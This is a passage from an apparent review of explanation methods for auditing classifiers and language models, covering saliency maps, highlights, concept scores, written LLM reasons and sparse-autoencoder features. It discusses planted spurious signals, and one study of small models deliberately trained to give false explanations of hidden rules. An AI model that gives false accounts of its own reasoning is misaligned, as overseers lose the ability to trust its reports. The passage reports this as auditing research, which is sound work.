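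### Faults that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether it matters if people know what to look for. They used datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In each dataset, they added a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. A model could then identify that class from the added signal alone.

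To check that a model had learned the fault, they took images that it assigned to other classes, added the signal and counted how many it reassigned to the planted class. They treated a model as faulty if it reassigned more than 85% of the images, and as sound if it reassigned fewer than 10%. This test is like adding "stupid" to harmless comments to see whether a toxicity classifier flags them.

They then measured how similar the saliency maps were on a scale where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows their results for integrated gradients and the text tag.

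| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, compared with a map marking only the tag | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, compared with a map marking only the tag | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an image without a tag, compared with each other | 0.35 | 0.39 |

In the first row, the faulty model's maps mark the tag, which helps an auditor who already suspects it. But for the blurred background, the corresponding figure for hand X-rays was only 0.19, so even an auditor who suspected the blur would probably not see it in the map.

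The second row shows a serious problem with using maps to confirm a suspected fault. The sound model didn't rely on the tag, but its maps marked it too, and for dogs almost as strongly as the faulty model's maps did. An auditor who already suspected the tag could easily see it marked and wrongly conclude that the sound model relied on it.

The third row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault in this situation. Their evidence is less clear, because 0.35 and 0.39 count as weak similarity on their own scale, so the two models' maps did differ. But an auditor normally has only one of the models, so they can't compare the maps to notice that something is wrong.

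They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as in the 2020 study. They told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. Others saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on something the user defined with example images, such as a tag. The table gives the median ratings.

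| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been told about the signals, those with explanations gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The paper marks these differences as statistically significant. Explanations therefore seem to have made people warier, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and the paper reasonably doesn't count it as a rejection. Telling people about the signals didn't lower the median among those with SmoothGrad maps. Only people who were told about the signals and also had concept scores clearly rejected the model. Concept scores can reveal a tag only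 if somebody thinks to test for tags.

### What a trained program can see in the maps

People might miss a fault because the maps contain no trace of it or because they can't recognise the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the person with a second classifier in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. This classifier guesses whether an explanation came from a faulty model or a sound one. The score is its accuracy, so 0.5 means it found no usable information.

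For each planted signal, researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to classify images. To tell the faulty models from the sound ones, they trained a second classifier on the explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on those from the remaining 30. On images of simple shapes, it classified saliency maps correctly 80% of the time when the signal was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image. Its accuracy was between 84% and 90% on images that lacked the signal but came from the class that the signal had marked in training.

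This result is consistent with the poor performance of people in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, because the two studies measure different things. The score measures how much a program can extract from the maps after seeing many examples from models with and without the fault, while the ratings record what people decide after looking at a few maps with no such training. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that the maps often contain the information in a form that people can't perceive.

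The faults are only partly unknown to the second classifier, despite the title of their paper. It isn't given the location of the signal, but it learns from labelled explanations of models with exactly the same planted fault. An auditor with a newly trained toxicity classifier has no such collection. The experiment doesn't show that a program trained to recognise squares could detect stripes, which would be closer to finding an unknown fault.

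Cardozo and colleagues raise a fair doubt about the similarity figures. They made artificial maps of pure noise, and Adebayo and colleagues' measure for known signals scored these at 0.97, almost the same as the 1.00 for ideal maps. Cardozo and colleagues' own score was 0.51 for noise and 0.82 for ideal maps. The similarity measure may work better on X-rays, since Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between their own random images, but small differences between its values probably mean little.

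### Auditing for a named bias

The experiment by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* is closer to the work of a real auditor looking for a particular fault. They studied hate speech classifiers that react to the mention of a social group. In each comment, they swapped the words that identified the group, for instance replacing a reference to black people with one to white people, and measured bias by how much the probability of the predicted label changed.

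In a small study, six annotators looked at 48 race-related comments that the classifiers had labelled correctly. Half the predictions came from BERT and half from Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. The annotators saw highlights and rated from 1 to 5 how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Some highlights were signed, which means they marked words for and against the label differently, and others were unsigned. The table compares the annotators' bias ratings with the measured bias and gives their ratings of how interpretable the highlights were.

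| Highlight | Signed? | Correlation with measured bias | Interpretability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size only | No | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention weights | No | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Gradient times input, size only | No | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Occlusion | Yes | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| SHAP | Yes | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input | Yes | −0.08 | 2.4 |

The two occlusion highlights contain the same scores, except that only one includes the sign, and annotators did better without it. Four of the six also found unsigned highlights more helpful because they were less noisy. This makes sense, since someone checking whether a classifier reacts to the word "black" needs to know that the word mattered, and the direction of its effect is an extra detail to keep track of.

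The study is far too small to settle the question. With the 48 comments as the sample, the 95% interval is roughly 0.17 to 0.64 for unsigned occlusion and 0.06 to 0.57 for signed occlusion, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The choice of method seems to matter more than the sign. The highlight that annotators found most interpretable was one of the least useful for detecting bias.

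A program could also use the scores to pick out biased predictions. Wang and colleagues ranked 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions by the size of the gradient-based score on the words for racial groups. In the top half, swapping those words changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 in the bottom half. The program was given the words to check, so it too was looking for a known fault. When the researchers used highlights to choose the least biased of several models, no highlighting method consistently did as well as swapping the words in a set of test comments and measuring the change.

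### Does it help to know what to look for?

Adebayo and colleagues propose that attributions can confirm a visible fault that an auditor already suspects but are little use for finding one the auditor doesn't suspect. This would explain why published demonstrations look so good, since the researchers usually knew the fault and chose examples that contained it. It also fits the "movie" fault, which Idahl and colleagues describe as easy to notice in the highlights when a sentence contains the word and undetectable when it doesn't.

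But people can sometimes find a fault without being told about it, as the graduate students did with snow and the Mechanical Turk workers did with Keith and Gregg. Knowing what to look for is also not always enough. People with SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty dog classifier no lower after learning about possible signals, and most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study missed faults in features they had been asked about.

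Two other conditions seem to explain the results better. The auditor has to see examples that contain the fault, and the highlighted feature has to look like a bad reason for the label. Snow and first names meet the second condition, but an insult aimed at women doesn't, because it is a good reason to predict abuse, just as "stupid" is a good reason to predict toxicity. Knowing about a fault can help with both conditions, since the auditor then knows which examples to pull up and which highlights to distrust.

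This account comes from comparing experiments that differ in many ways, and no single experiment has varied both conditions. Much of the evidence comes from images. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar test on text classifiers, in which Bastings and colleagues (2021) found that an attribution method's success depended on the task and the kind of planted signal.

Highlights are also limited as a way to confirm a suspicion, because the maps marked the tag even for models that were not faulty. An edit is more reliable, and Adebayo and colleagues used one to find out which of their models were faulty.

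## Sentences, concepts and written reasons instead of highlighted words

An auditor can recognise a fault from highlights only if the marked word looks like a bad reason for the label, but many words don't look like a reason at all. For example, in a classifier that sorts product reviews into positive and negative, "problems" can be a strong sign of a positive review because satisfied customers often write "no more problems" or "without any problems". A highlight shows that the word affected the classification, but the reader has to guess why.

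Researchers have tried to supply the reason that highlighted words leave out by marking longer pieces of text, adding information about the training data, or stating the reason in words. Many of their studies measure whether people like these explanations, which is easier than measuring whether people find more errors.

### Phrases and sentences

The simplest remedy is to score larger pieces of text. A program can run the classifier on each sentence separately, as in the study of medical articles, or delete each sentence in turn and measure how much the output changes. It can also calculate Shapley values for sentences instead of words, which takes far less computation because there are fewer pieces to combine.

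Highlighting a whole sentence can lead readers to give a classifier too much credit. Suppose a review ends with "No problems so far", and the whole sentence is highlighted in green as evidence for a positive label. This looks sensible, but the classifier may be counting single words and ignoring "no". If so, it will also treat "problems" as a good sign in "Constant problems since May". A highlight on "problems" alone would look odd and might make an auditor suspicious.

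*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains the answers of large language models and lets the user decide where each piece of the text begins and ends. It removes random combinations of pieces, asks the model for ten answers to each shortened version, and counts how often the answers contain a chosen word, such as "no". It then estimates a Shapley value for each piece from these counts.

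In their example, GPT-4o mini correctly decided not to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The two sentences with the highest scores contained the relevant facts: the restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer doesn't like raw meat. To check whether the model had noticed that tartare was the only dish, the user had phrases such as "only dish" scored separately. These also got high scores, and the user concluded that the model had reasoned correctly.

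A user who keeps dividing the text until the colours match the reasoning they expected may only be confirming a belief. As a safeguard, CafGa shows a fidelity score, which measures how quickly the answer changes as the program removes the highest-scoring pieces. The score rose from 0.77 to 0.96 when the user divided the sentences. Some of that rise may come from the smaller size of the pieces, because the program could remove the decisive words without the rest of the sentence.

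Ten people made explanations with CafGa, and four machine learning experts compared these with explanations from two automatic methods. The experts found the human-made explanation the most helpful in 64% of comparisons. They judged how well each explanation informed them about the model's logic and correctness, but Boyle and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped them spot wrong answers. The tool also takes some learning. The four novices rated its ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 from the six people with machine learning experience.

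### Explaining an odd word from the training data

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, looked for the missing reasons in the training data. They trained a simple classifier on Amazon reviews for each of five product categories and picked out predictive words whose link to positive or negative sentiment seemed wrong. "Fit" predicted negative reviews because customers tend to mention fit when a product doesn't fit. "Minutes" predicted positive reviews for car products, because people install them in minutes, but negative reviews for pet products, because they break within minutes.

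The researchers built three tools to explain such words. The first was a pie chart of how many training reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative. The second listed 25 reviews of each kind. The third showed short phrases from the reviews. A program finds these phrases by starting with the odd word and adding its neighbours until a language model gives the phrase a probability above 80% of expressing the relevant sentiment. It then selects phrases that are common and differ from one another.

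In the experiment, 300 crowdworkers each judged four odd words. They guessed whether each word pointed to a positive or negative review, listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Some workers had no tools, and the others had one or two. The table shows which tools led to a statistically significant improvement over having none.

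| Tools | Right sentiment | Right sentiment and accepted the word as evidence | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Pie chart and reviews | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pie chart and phrases | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People without tools got the sentiment right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The pie chart helped, which is unsurprising because it almost showed them the answer. But people who had only the chart couldn't explain the answer any better, and they did not find the system more understandable or trustworthy. Those with two tools did, although no tool made people more confident in their judgments.

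This is better evidence than a preference rating, but every word in the test was a genuine clue. Accepting a word as evidence was therefore always correct, and a tool that led people to accept any word would have done well. An auditor also has to reject words such as "Posting", which helped to identify messages about atheism only because of a quirk in the training data. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a model's behaviour without understanding it.

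The phrases could still help an auditor explain a known error. Someone who sees "no more problems" next to the odd word can guess that the classifier will misclassify reviews that complain about problems, then test that guess by editing the text.

Nearby words can't always explain why a word is a clue. For instance, no single phrase shows why "Chicago" points to a fake hotel review. In their later work on hotel reviews, Qu and colleagues therefore gave four language models a list of 30 predictive words and asked what writing habits might explain them. The models' suggestions came to nine patterns, the same kind of descriptions that eight people discussed in the lab study.

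The researchers then tested whether the patterns helped the same language models tell fake reviews from genuine ones. All four models improved, by about 2 to 5 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 66.9% without patterns to 69.6% with them. Its accuracy was lower than without patterns when it had to propose them from its general knowledge instead of the word list (59.9%), and when they were drawn from 60 sample reviews (62.7%). A list of patterns can therefore lower accuracy if nobody has checked it against data. The test covered all nine patterns at once, so some of them may be wrong. The patterns also describe how people write reviews, and may not describe how the classifier works.

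Qu and colleagues also report a 2025 crowd experiment with 220 people. Those who saw the patterns were significantly better at spotting fake reviews without a classifier's help than those who saw only the predictive words. This gain in performance, not just in ratings, shows that people learned something about fake reviews from the patterns. That knowledge might help them notice a classifier's mistakes, but finding mistakes wasn't part of the task.

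### Written reasons for fake reviews

A language model can also write a separate reason for each prediction. Participants in a study by Naveed and colleagues preferred such reasons to highlighted words. The researchers began by asking ten people how they recognise a fake review. They tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned good and bad points, and to distrust long or polished ones that sounded like advertising. The researchers wrote these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT, which classified each review and explained how a reader would react to the cues. A second prompt turned the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for online shoppers.

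For one review, the explanation pointed out that the writer had bought the product both as a Christmas present for a daughter and as a birthday present for a son. Highlighted words cannot express a contradiction like this, even if they include "daughter" and "son".

The 166 participants compared the two kinds of explanation on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better). The average was 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.20 for help with decisions and 0.83 for how little mental effort they required. These differences are large, but they reflect opinions about explanations for six reviews that ChatGPT had classified correctly, so a persuasive explanation could not have misled anyone. The highlights also came from a different classifier, so participants were not comparing two explanations of the same prediction.

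The method is risky for auditors because the researchers designed the reasons to match what readers already believe, and did not test whether the reasons reflected what drove ChatGPT's answer. Readers' beliefs can be wrong. One interviewee had mistaken a fake review for a real one because it used plain English and repeated itself. If ChatGPT made the same mistake and gave the same reason, that reader would probably find the explanation excellent.

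### A detector made of described features

Another approach is to rebuild the classifier from parts that already have descriptions. The detector of AI-written text in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same kind of features as SAEfarer, the tool that ranks features by their errors. Its developers built it in five steps:

1. They trained Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, to tell AI-written text from human-written text.
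2. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's internal activity at four depths.
3. For each feature, a second language model, Gemini, read ten snippets with different levels of activity and wrote a description of at most 20 words.
4. Gemini then used the description to guess how active the feature was in 50 texts. The developers kept the feature only if the guesses had a high enough correlation with the real activity, for example above 0.7.
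5. They trained a linear classifier on the remaining features.

The final score is a simple sum,

z = Σ wᵢ × hᵢ

where hᵢ is the strongest activity of feature i anywhere in the text and wᵢ is its weight. Each product is that feature's exact contribution, as in the linear model of the puppy comment. The sum explains the rebuilt detector, though, which need not make the same decisions as the original.

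The rebuilt detector performed much like the original. Its F1 score was 0.97 on texts similar to its training data, compared with the original's 0.98, and both scored 0.75 on a set of less familiar texts. A version that used Gemma 2 without first training it as a detector scored 0.92 on the less familiar texts.

The developers then inspected the most influential features in detectors of AI-written peer reviews. These detectors were almost perfect, which made the developers suspect that the data contained an artificial giveaway. The table shows some of the features and the number of reviews in which each was active.

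| What the feature responds to | Verdict it supports | Human-written reviews | AI-written reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colon after a bold heading | AI | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | AI | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "thorough" | AI | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | Human | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | Human | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| Closing bracket, then a full stop | Human | 45,779 | 30 |

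Several of the strongest clues are formatting marks. A double colon after a bold heading identifies an AI-written review almost perfectly in this dataset, but it may reflect how the researchers generated the reviews more than how AI writes in general. A person who formatted a review this way could be falsely accused of using AI. An auditor who reads a description of this clue can at least recognise that the evidence is weak.

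The developers argue that such marks may be fair evidence if AI systems show them consistently in different settings, though they cite other researchers who recommend that detectors ignore them all. They found other questionable clues on a broader collection of texts. The detector that used Gemma 2 without further training relied heavily on web page code and the standard wording of software licences, which are signs of a text's source more than of its author.

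The developers did this inspection themselves, without a user study. They knew the data and had reason to suspect a giveaway, so their success doesn't show that an instructor or journal editor would notice the same thing. The result is still encouraging because nobody had planted these clues, and the descriptions revealed them in a detector that made almost no errors. An auditor who read only its mistakes would have had very little evidence to work with.

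The descriptions can also mislead. Gemini described one of the features that most strongly indicated AI writing as academic review feedback or peer review decisions. That description fits every text in the dataset, yet the feature was active in 96,612 AI-written reviews and only 229 human ones. The feature must be responding to something narrower that the description leaves out, even though the description passed the check with a score of 0.87.

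The developers acknowledge that descriptions are often too broad. For example, a feature might respond to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every snippet with "Tom" also contains "Hello", Gemini may describe the feature as responding to "Tom", and the check won't reveal the mistake. When the developers turned a sample of descriptions into search patterns, about half matched the features' activity almost perfectly. The rest matched too much text, to varying degrees.

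### Written reasons and wrong answers

Some evidence suggests that written reasons improve decisions. *LLM4Trust* (2026) describes a study in which 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether something deserved trust. When they could read a language model's reasons, their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But they may simply have followed a model that is usually right.

Two other experiments from 2026 measured how people handled wrong answers or faulty reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of them could not solve. Each person saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly.

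One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the text that the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth group saw an argument for the answer, and a fifth saw arguments for and against it, all written by a different language model.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
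| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing a reasoning trace made people accept more right answers but not more wrong ones. It helped them tell the two apart as well as seeing arguments for and against an answer did, and people who saw no explanation were the worst at this. These figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

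The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by only about 4 points, while arguments for and against reduced it by about 7. With 25 people per group, either difference could easily be due to chance. Two-sided arguments could plausibly work better, especially for an auditor whose job is to catch errors, but a larger study is needed to test this.

People's ratings of how helpful an explanation was were a poor guide to whether they judged the answer correctly. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the reasoning trace, although the model that wrote the argument had not produced the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning, while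 a clear one can reassure people too much. In the study of 28 volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers, written reasons likewise raised confidence far more than accuracy.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether the layout of the reasoning matters. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, logic and general knowledge problems in six formats, and the researchers planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people tried to find the errors and later named the format they preferred, though five saw no difference between the formats.

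| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several solutions | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for locating errors. People most often said that a series of smaller problems was best for this, and it did well, but it also produced the most false alarms. Plain steps were the best format for locating errors and produced the fewest false alarms.

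The lowest and highest false alarm rates are consistent with 2 cases out of 26 and 5 out of 24, so they differ less than they appear to. Only two votes separate the plan and the plain steps in preference. The gap in locating errors is much larger, at roughly 21 of 22 for the plain steps and 12 of 21 for the plan.

Some of the differences may come from the errors themselves. For the general knowledge questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the template format and the series of smaller problems, so people did not search for the same errors in every format. This doesn't affect the gap between plain steps and the plan, because both had planted errors only in arithmetic and logic.

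## How much information an explanation holds and how much people use

Explanations often fail to improve people's decisions. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which adding an explanation made no significant difference to how well people decided. A result like this doesn't show why the explanations didn't help. If they lack the information an auditor needs, someone has to find better ones. If people fail to extract information that is there, training or a clearer display might help.

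To find out whether an explanation holds too little information or people don't use the information it holds, researchers estimate how well anyone could do with the explanation and compare that with how well people do. They calculate this estimate or get it by giving the explanation to a computer program.

### The best possible use of a highlight

Guo and colleagues break a decision into four parts. The state is what the person doesn't know, such as whether a flagged comment is toxic. The signal is what the person sees, such as the text, the prediction and the highlight. The action is what the person does, here keeping or removing the flag. The payoff u(a, s) is the number of points that action a earns in state s.

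An ideal decision-maker knows how often each signal goes with each state and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. On average, this earns

R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) × maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v]

where p(v) is the probability of signal v. The value of the signal is R(V) minus the most that someone could earn by taking the same action every time.

In an invented example, a classifier flags 100 comments, 60 of which are toxic. The highlight on each comment looks either sensible or odd, but a moderator judges the comments without seeing the highlights. The moderator earns one point for each right decision and nothing for a wrong one.

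| Moderator's judgement | Highlight | Toxic | Harmless | Best action | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Sensible | 49 | 7 | Keep flag | 49 |
| Toxic | Odd | 4 | 8 | Remove flag | 8 |
| Harmless | Sensible | 3 | 9 | Remove flag | 9 |
| Harmless | Odd | 4 | 16 | Remove flag | 16 |

The moderator would earn 60 points by keeping every flag, 76 by judging only how the highlights look, and 78 by using their own judgement alone. The best combination of their judgement and the highlights would earn 82, which is 4 more than their judgement alone. If the moderator earns 79 points when the highlights are visible, they are gaining only 1 of those 4 points, and training might help. If the best combination had also earned 78, teaching the moderator to tell sensible highlights from odd ones would not help.

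The value of the highlights also depends on the payoff. Suppose that removing the flag from a toxic comment now loses the moderator 2 points. The moderator's own judgement then earns 64 points, and so does the best combination of judgement and highlights. The highlights add nothing because, with this penalty, an odd highlight is no longer a good enough reason to remove a flag.

A highlight could also help indirectly, by prompting the moderator to reread a comment and notice something in the text. The limit is then what an ideal reader could learn from the text, which might be 95 points. Guo and colleagues prove that this ideal reader would gain nothing from the highlight, because a program calculates it from the text and the prediction and adds no other information about the comment. Anyone who expects highlights to help a moderator therefore assumes that people miss some of what the text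 contains.

The proof does not apply to an auditor looking for a systematic fault, because that auditor is unsure about the model rather than the comment. A sound classifier and a faulty one can both flag the same comment while their highlights differ, so even an ideal reader can learn something new from a highlight.

The ideal payoff is hard to estimate for real texts. If every text is different, a calculation that treats each one as a separate signal will give the ideal reader a perfect score. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar texts and checking the result on texts they had set aside, so their benchmarks depend partly on the grouping.

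### Recalculating earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlights raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). But highlighting random words, which adds no information about the review, still raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Much of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than which words were highlighted, perhaps closer reading or more willingness to follow the classifier.

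In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Highlights changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points, depending on the type of highlight and the product. The changes were small because, according to the calculation, most of the highlights held almost no information beyond what people's own judgements already contained. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers could have predicted this failure from a small pilot without explanations.

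They also created an audit task by training one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for a human auditor, read a prompt and one model's continuation of it, then judged whether that model's training data was toxic. It could also see descriptions of up to five sparse autoencoder features. The top three features held nearly all the available information, but Qwen made poor use of it. Its accuracy rose by only 2 points with those three features and by 4 with all five.

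### The same task for a program and for people

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network, in place of a human auditor, to detect the false ages in census data that only 4 of the 11 data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had found. They drew many samples from the data, put false ages in about half of them, and trained a model to predict income on each sample. The network received 1,000 of a model's predictions, usually with explanations, and had to decide whether the model's training data contained the false ages.

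Eighty Mechanical Turk workers did the same task, 20 with each type of information. They saw the 1,000 cases as scatter plots. After practising on 15 models with feedback, they judged another 15 without feedback.

| Information | Network's accuracy | Workers' accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| Generalized additive model | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
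| Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The network and the workers did best with the same explanations. But the workers missed about a third of the answers even when the explanations contained everything needed for a perfect score. With LIME, the network found a weak signal, while the workers did no better than guessing. With predictions alone, the workers did worse than guessing, probably because some of them mistook a harmless feature of the charts for the fault.

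The network had an advantage in this comparison because it could learn from hundreds of solved examples, while the workers had 15. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using the network to rank explanations, not to predict how well people will do.

Much of the information lay in the pattern across many predictions. The network was right 63% of the time when given the SHAP scores for one prediction per model, 84% with ten predictions and almost 100% with a hundred. Its accuracy also depended on how many ages were corrupted. Chen and colleagues found that corrupting 30% of the high earners' ages matched the charts in the original study better than the reported 10%. When they corrupted only 5%, the network's accuracy fell to 81% with SHAP and 59% with the additive model.

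They found the opposite problem in a test with dog photographs, where the fault was wrong training labels. A network given each photograph with the predicted breed detected the fault more than 95% of the time. When given saliency maps instead of predictions, it detected the fault only 50% to 65% of the time. People in the earlier dog-breed study, who relied on the predicted labels and largely ignored the maps, were apparently using the better evidence.

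But a program's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing. In another task, programs had to use LIME scores to decide whether increasing a feature would raise a model's output. One type of program was right 48% of the time after 16 training examples and 99.6% after 64, while the neural network reached 94.5% with only 16. A researcher who tested only the first type, with 16 examples, would have wrongly concluded that the LIME scores lacked the information.

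The reverse can also happen: in the hate speech audit, a program made good use of gradient scores that had hardly helped the annotators.

### When attribution adds to questioning the model

A large language model can reason about an explanation without special training, which makes it a closer stand-in for an auditor examining an unfamiliar classifier. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 as the auditor. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2, to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. For example, a rule might use only a car's age and colour, out of ten listed properties, to decide whether to buy it. They taught some models to explain their true rule, some to give a false one, and some to answer without explaining.

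GPT-5.1 saw ten descriptions with a model's answers and, in most conditions, the output of one extra tool. It wrote down what it thought the rule was, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new descriptions. The table shows how often GPT-4.1's answers matched the model's.

| Added to the ten examples | Model taught no explanation | Model taught the true explanation | Model taught a false explanation |
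|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient scores | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing, which maps internal steps | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model explained itself truthfully, questioning it worked better than any attribution method. When the explanation was false, gradients beat questioning by 4.5 points and relevance patching beat it by 5.6. When the model had not learned to explain itself, they beat it by 1.5 and 3.3 points. Each figure in the table has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

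Zhong and colleagues report that attribution adds 3 to 5 points over the ten examples alone. This is the right comparison for an ordinary toxicity classifier, which returns only a score and can't be asked for its reasons. Someone auditing a chatbot can ask for reasons but usually doesn't know whether they are true. Relevance patching gave similar accuracy in all three cases, while the usefulness of the model's own explanation varied by almost 9 points.

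The attribution scores also held more information than these accuracies suggest. Zhong and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well GPT-5.1 identified the right properties. For models that hadn't learned to explain themselves, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. It raised accuracy much less because GPT-5.1 also had to work out the cutoffs, such as how old a car could be, and the attribution scores revealed little about those.

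The output of most of the other tools held little information about the hidden rule. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a property was part of the rule. The share was 56% for relevance patching and at most about 2% for the other tools they analysed, except plain gradients. Some of these tools gave high scores to particular properties whether or not the model used them, so even a more skilful auditor could not have learned much from the scores.

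The rules were short and artificial, the model was small, and the auditor couldn't choose which examples to see. Relevance patching's advantage over examples alone was about 10 points with three examples and shrank as the number of examples grew. An auditor who can run many well-chosen edits may gain less from attribution than the table suggests.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, when a function's inputs were called "max" and "min", the language model Gemma 3 misdescribed the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. They collected 1,294 claims about Gemma, some true and some false, each stating that a particular edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred.

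Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one 81.4% of the time. When it also had one of three tools that describe Gemma's internal activity, the figure was between 80.8% and 81.2%. The tools didn't improve GPT-5.5's score either, and one of them reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 79.3% to 65.4%.

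The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined one tool's written descriptions for 479 edits that changed the behaviour, and found an explicit statement of cause for only three. Weaker clues were common, but Opus could already get most of that information from the conversation. The descriptions also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which improved its answers about edits that had none but worsened its answers about the rest.

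None of the three tools was a token attribution, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from gradients in *Pando*. It does suggest caution about tests with planted faults, since similar tools had helped in earlier audits of that kind. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake is more likely to be something ordinary, like the name "max".

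The researchers barred the auditor from making edits, since one edit would have revealed the answer. Their test is therefore most relevant when an auditor can't run a clean edit, and less relevant to ordinary text classifiers, where editing is easy.

### Finding planted flaws without an explanation

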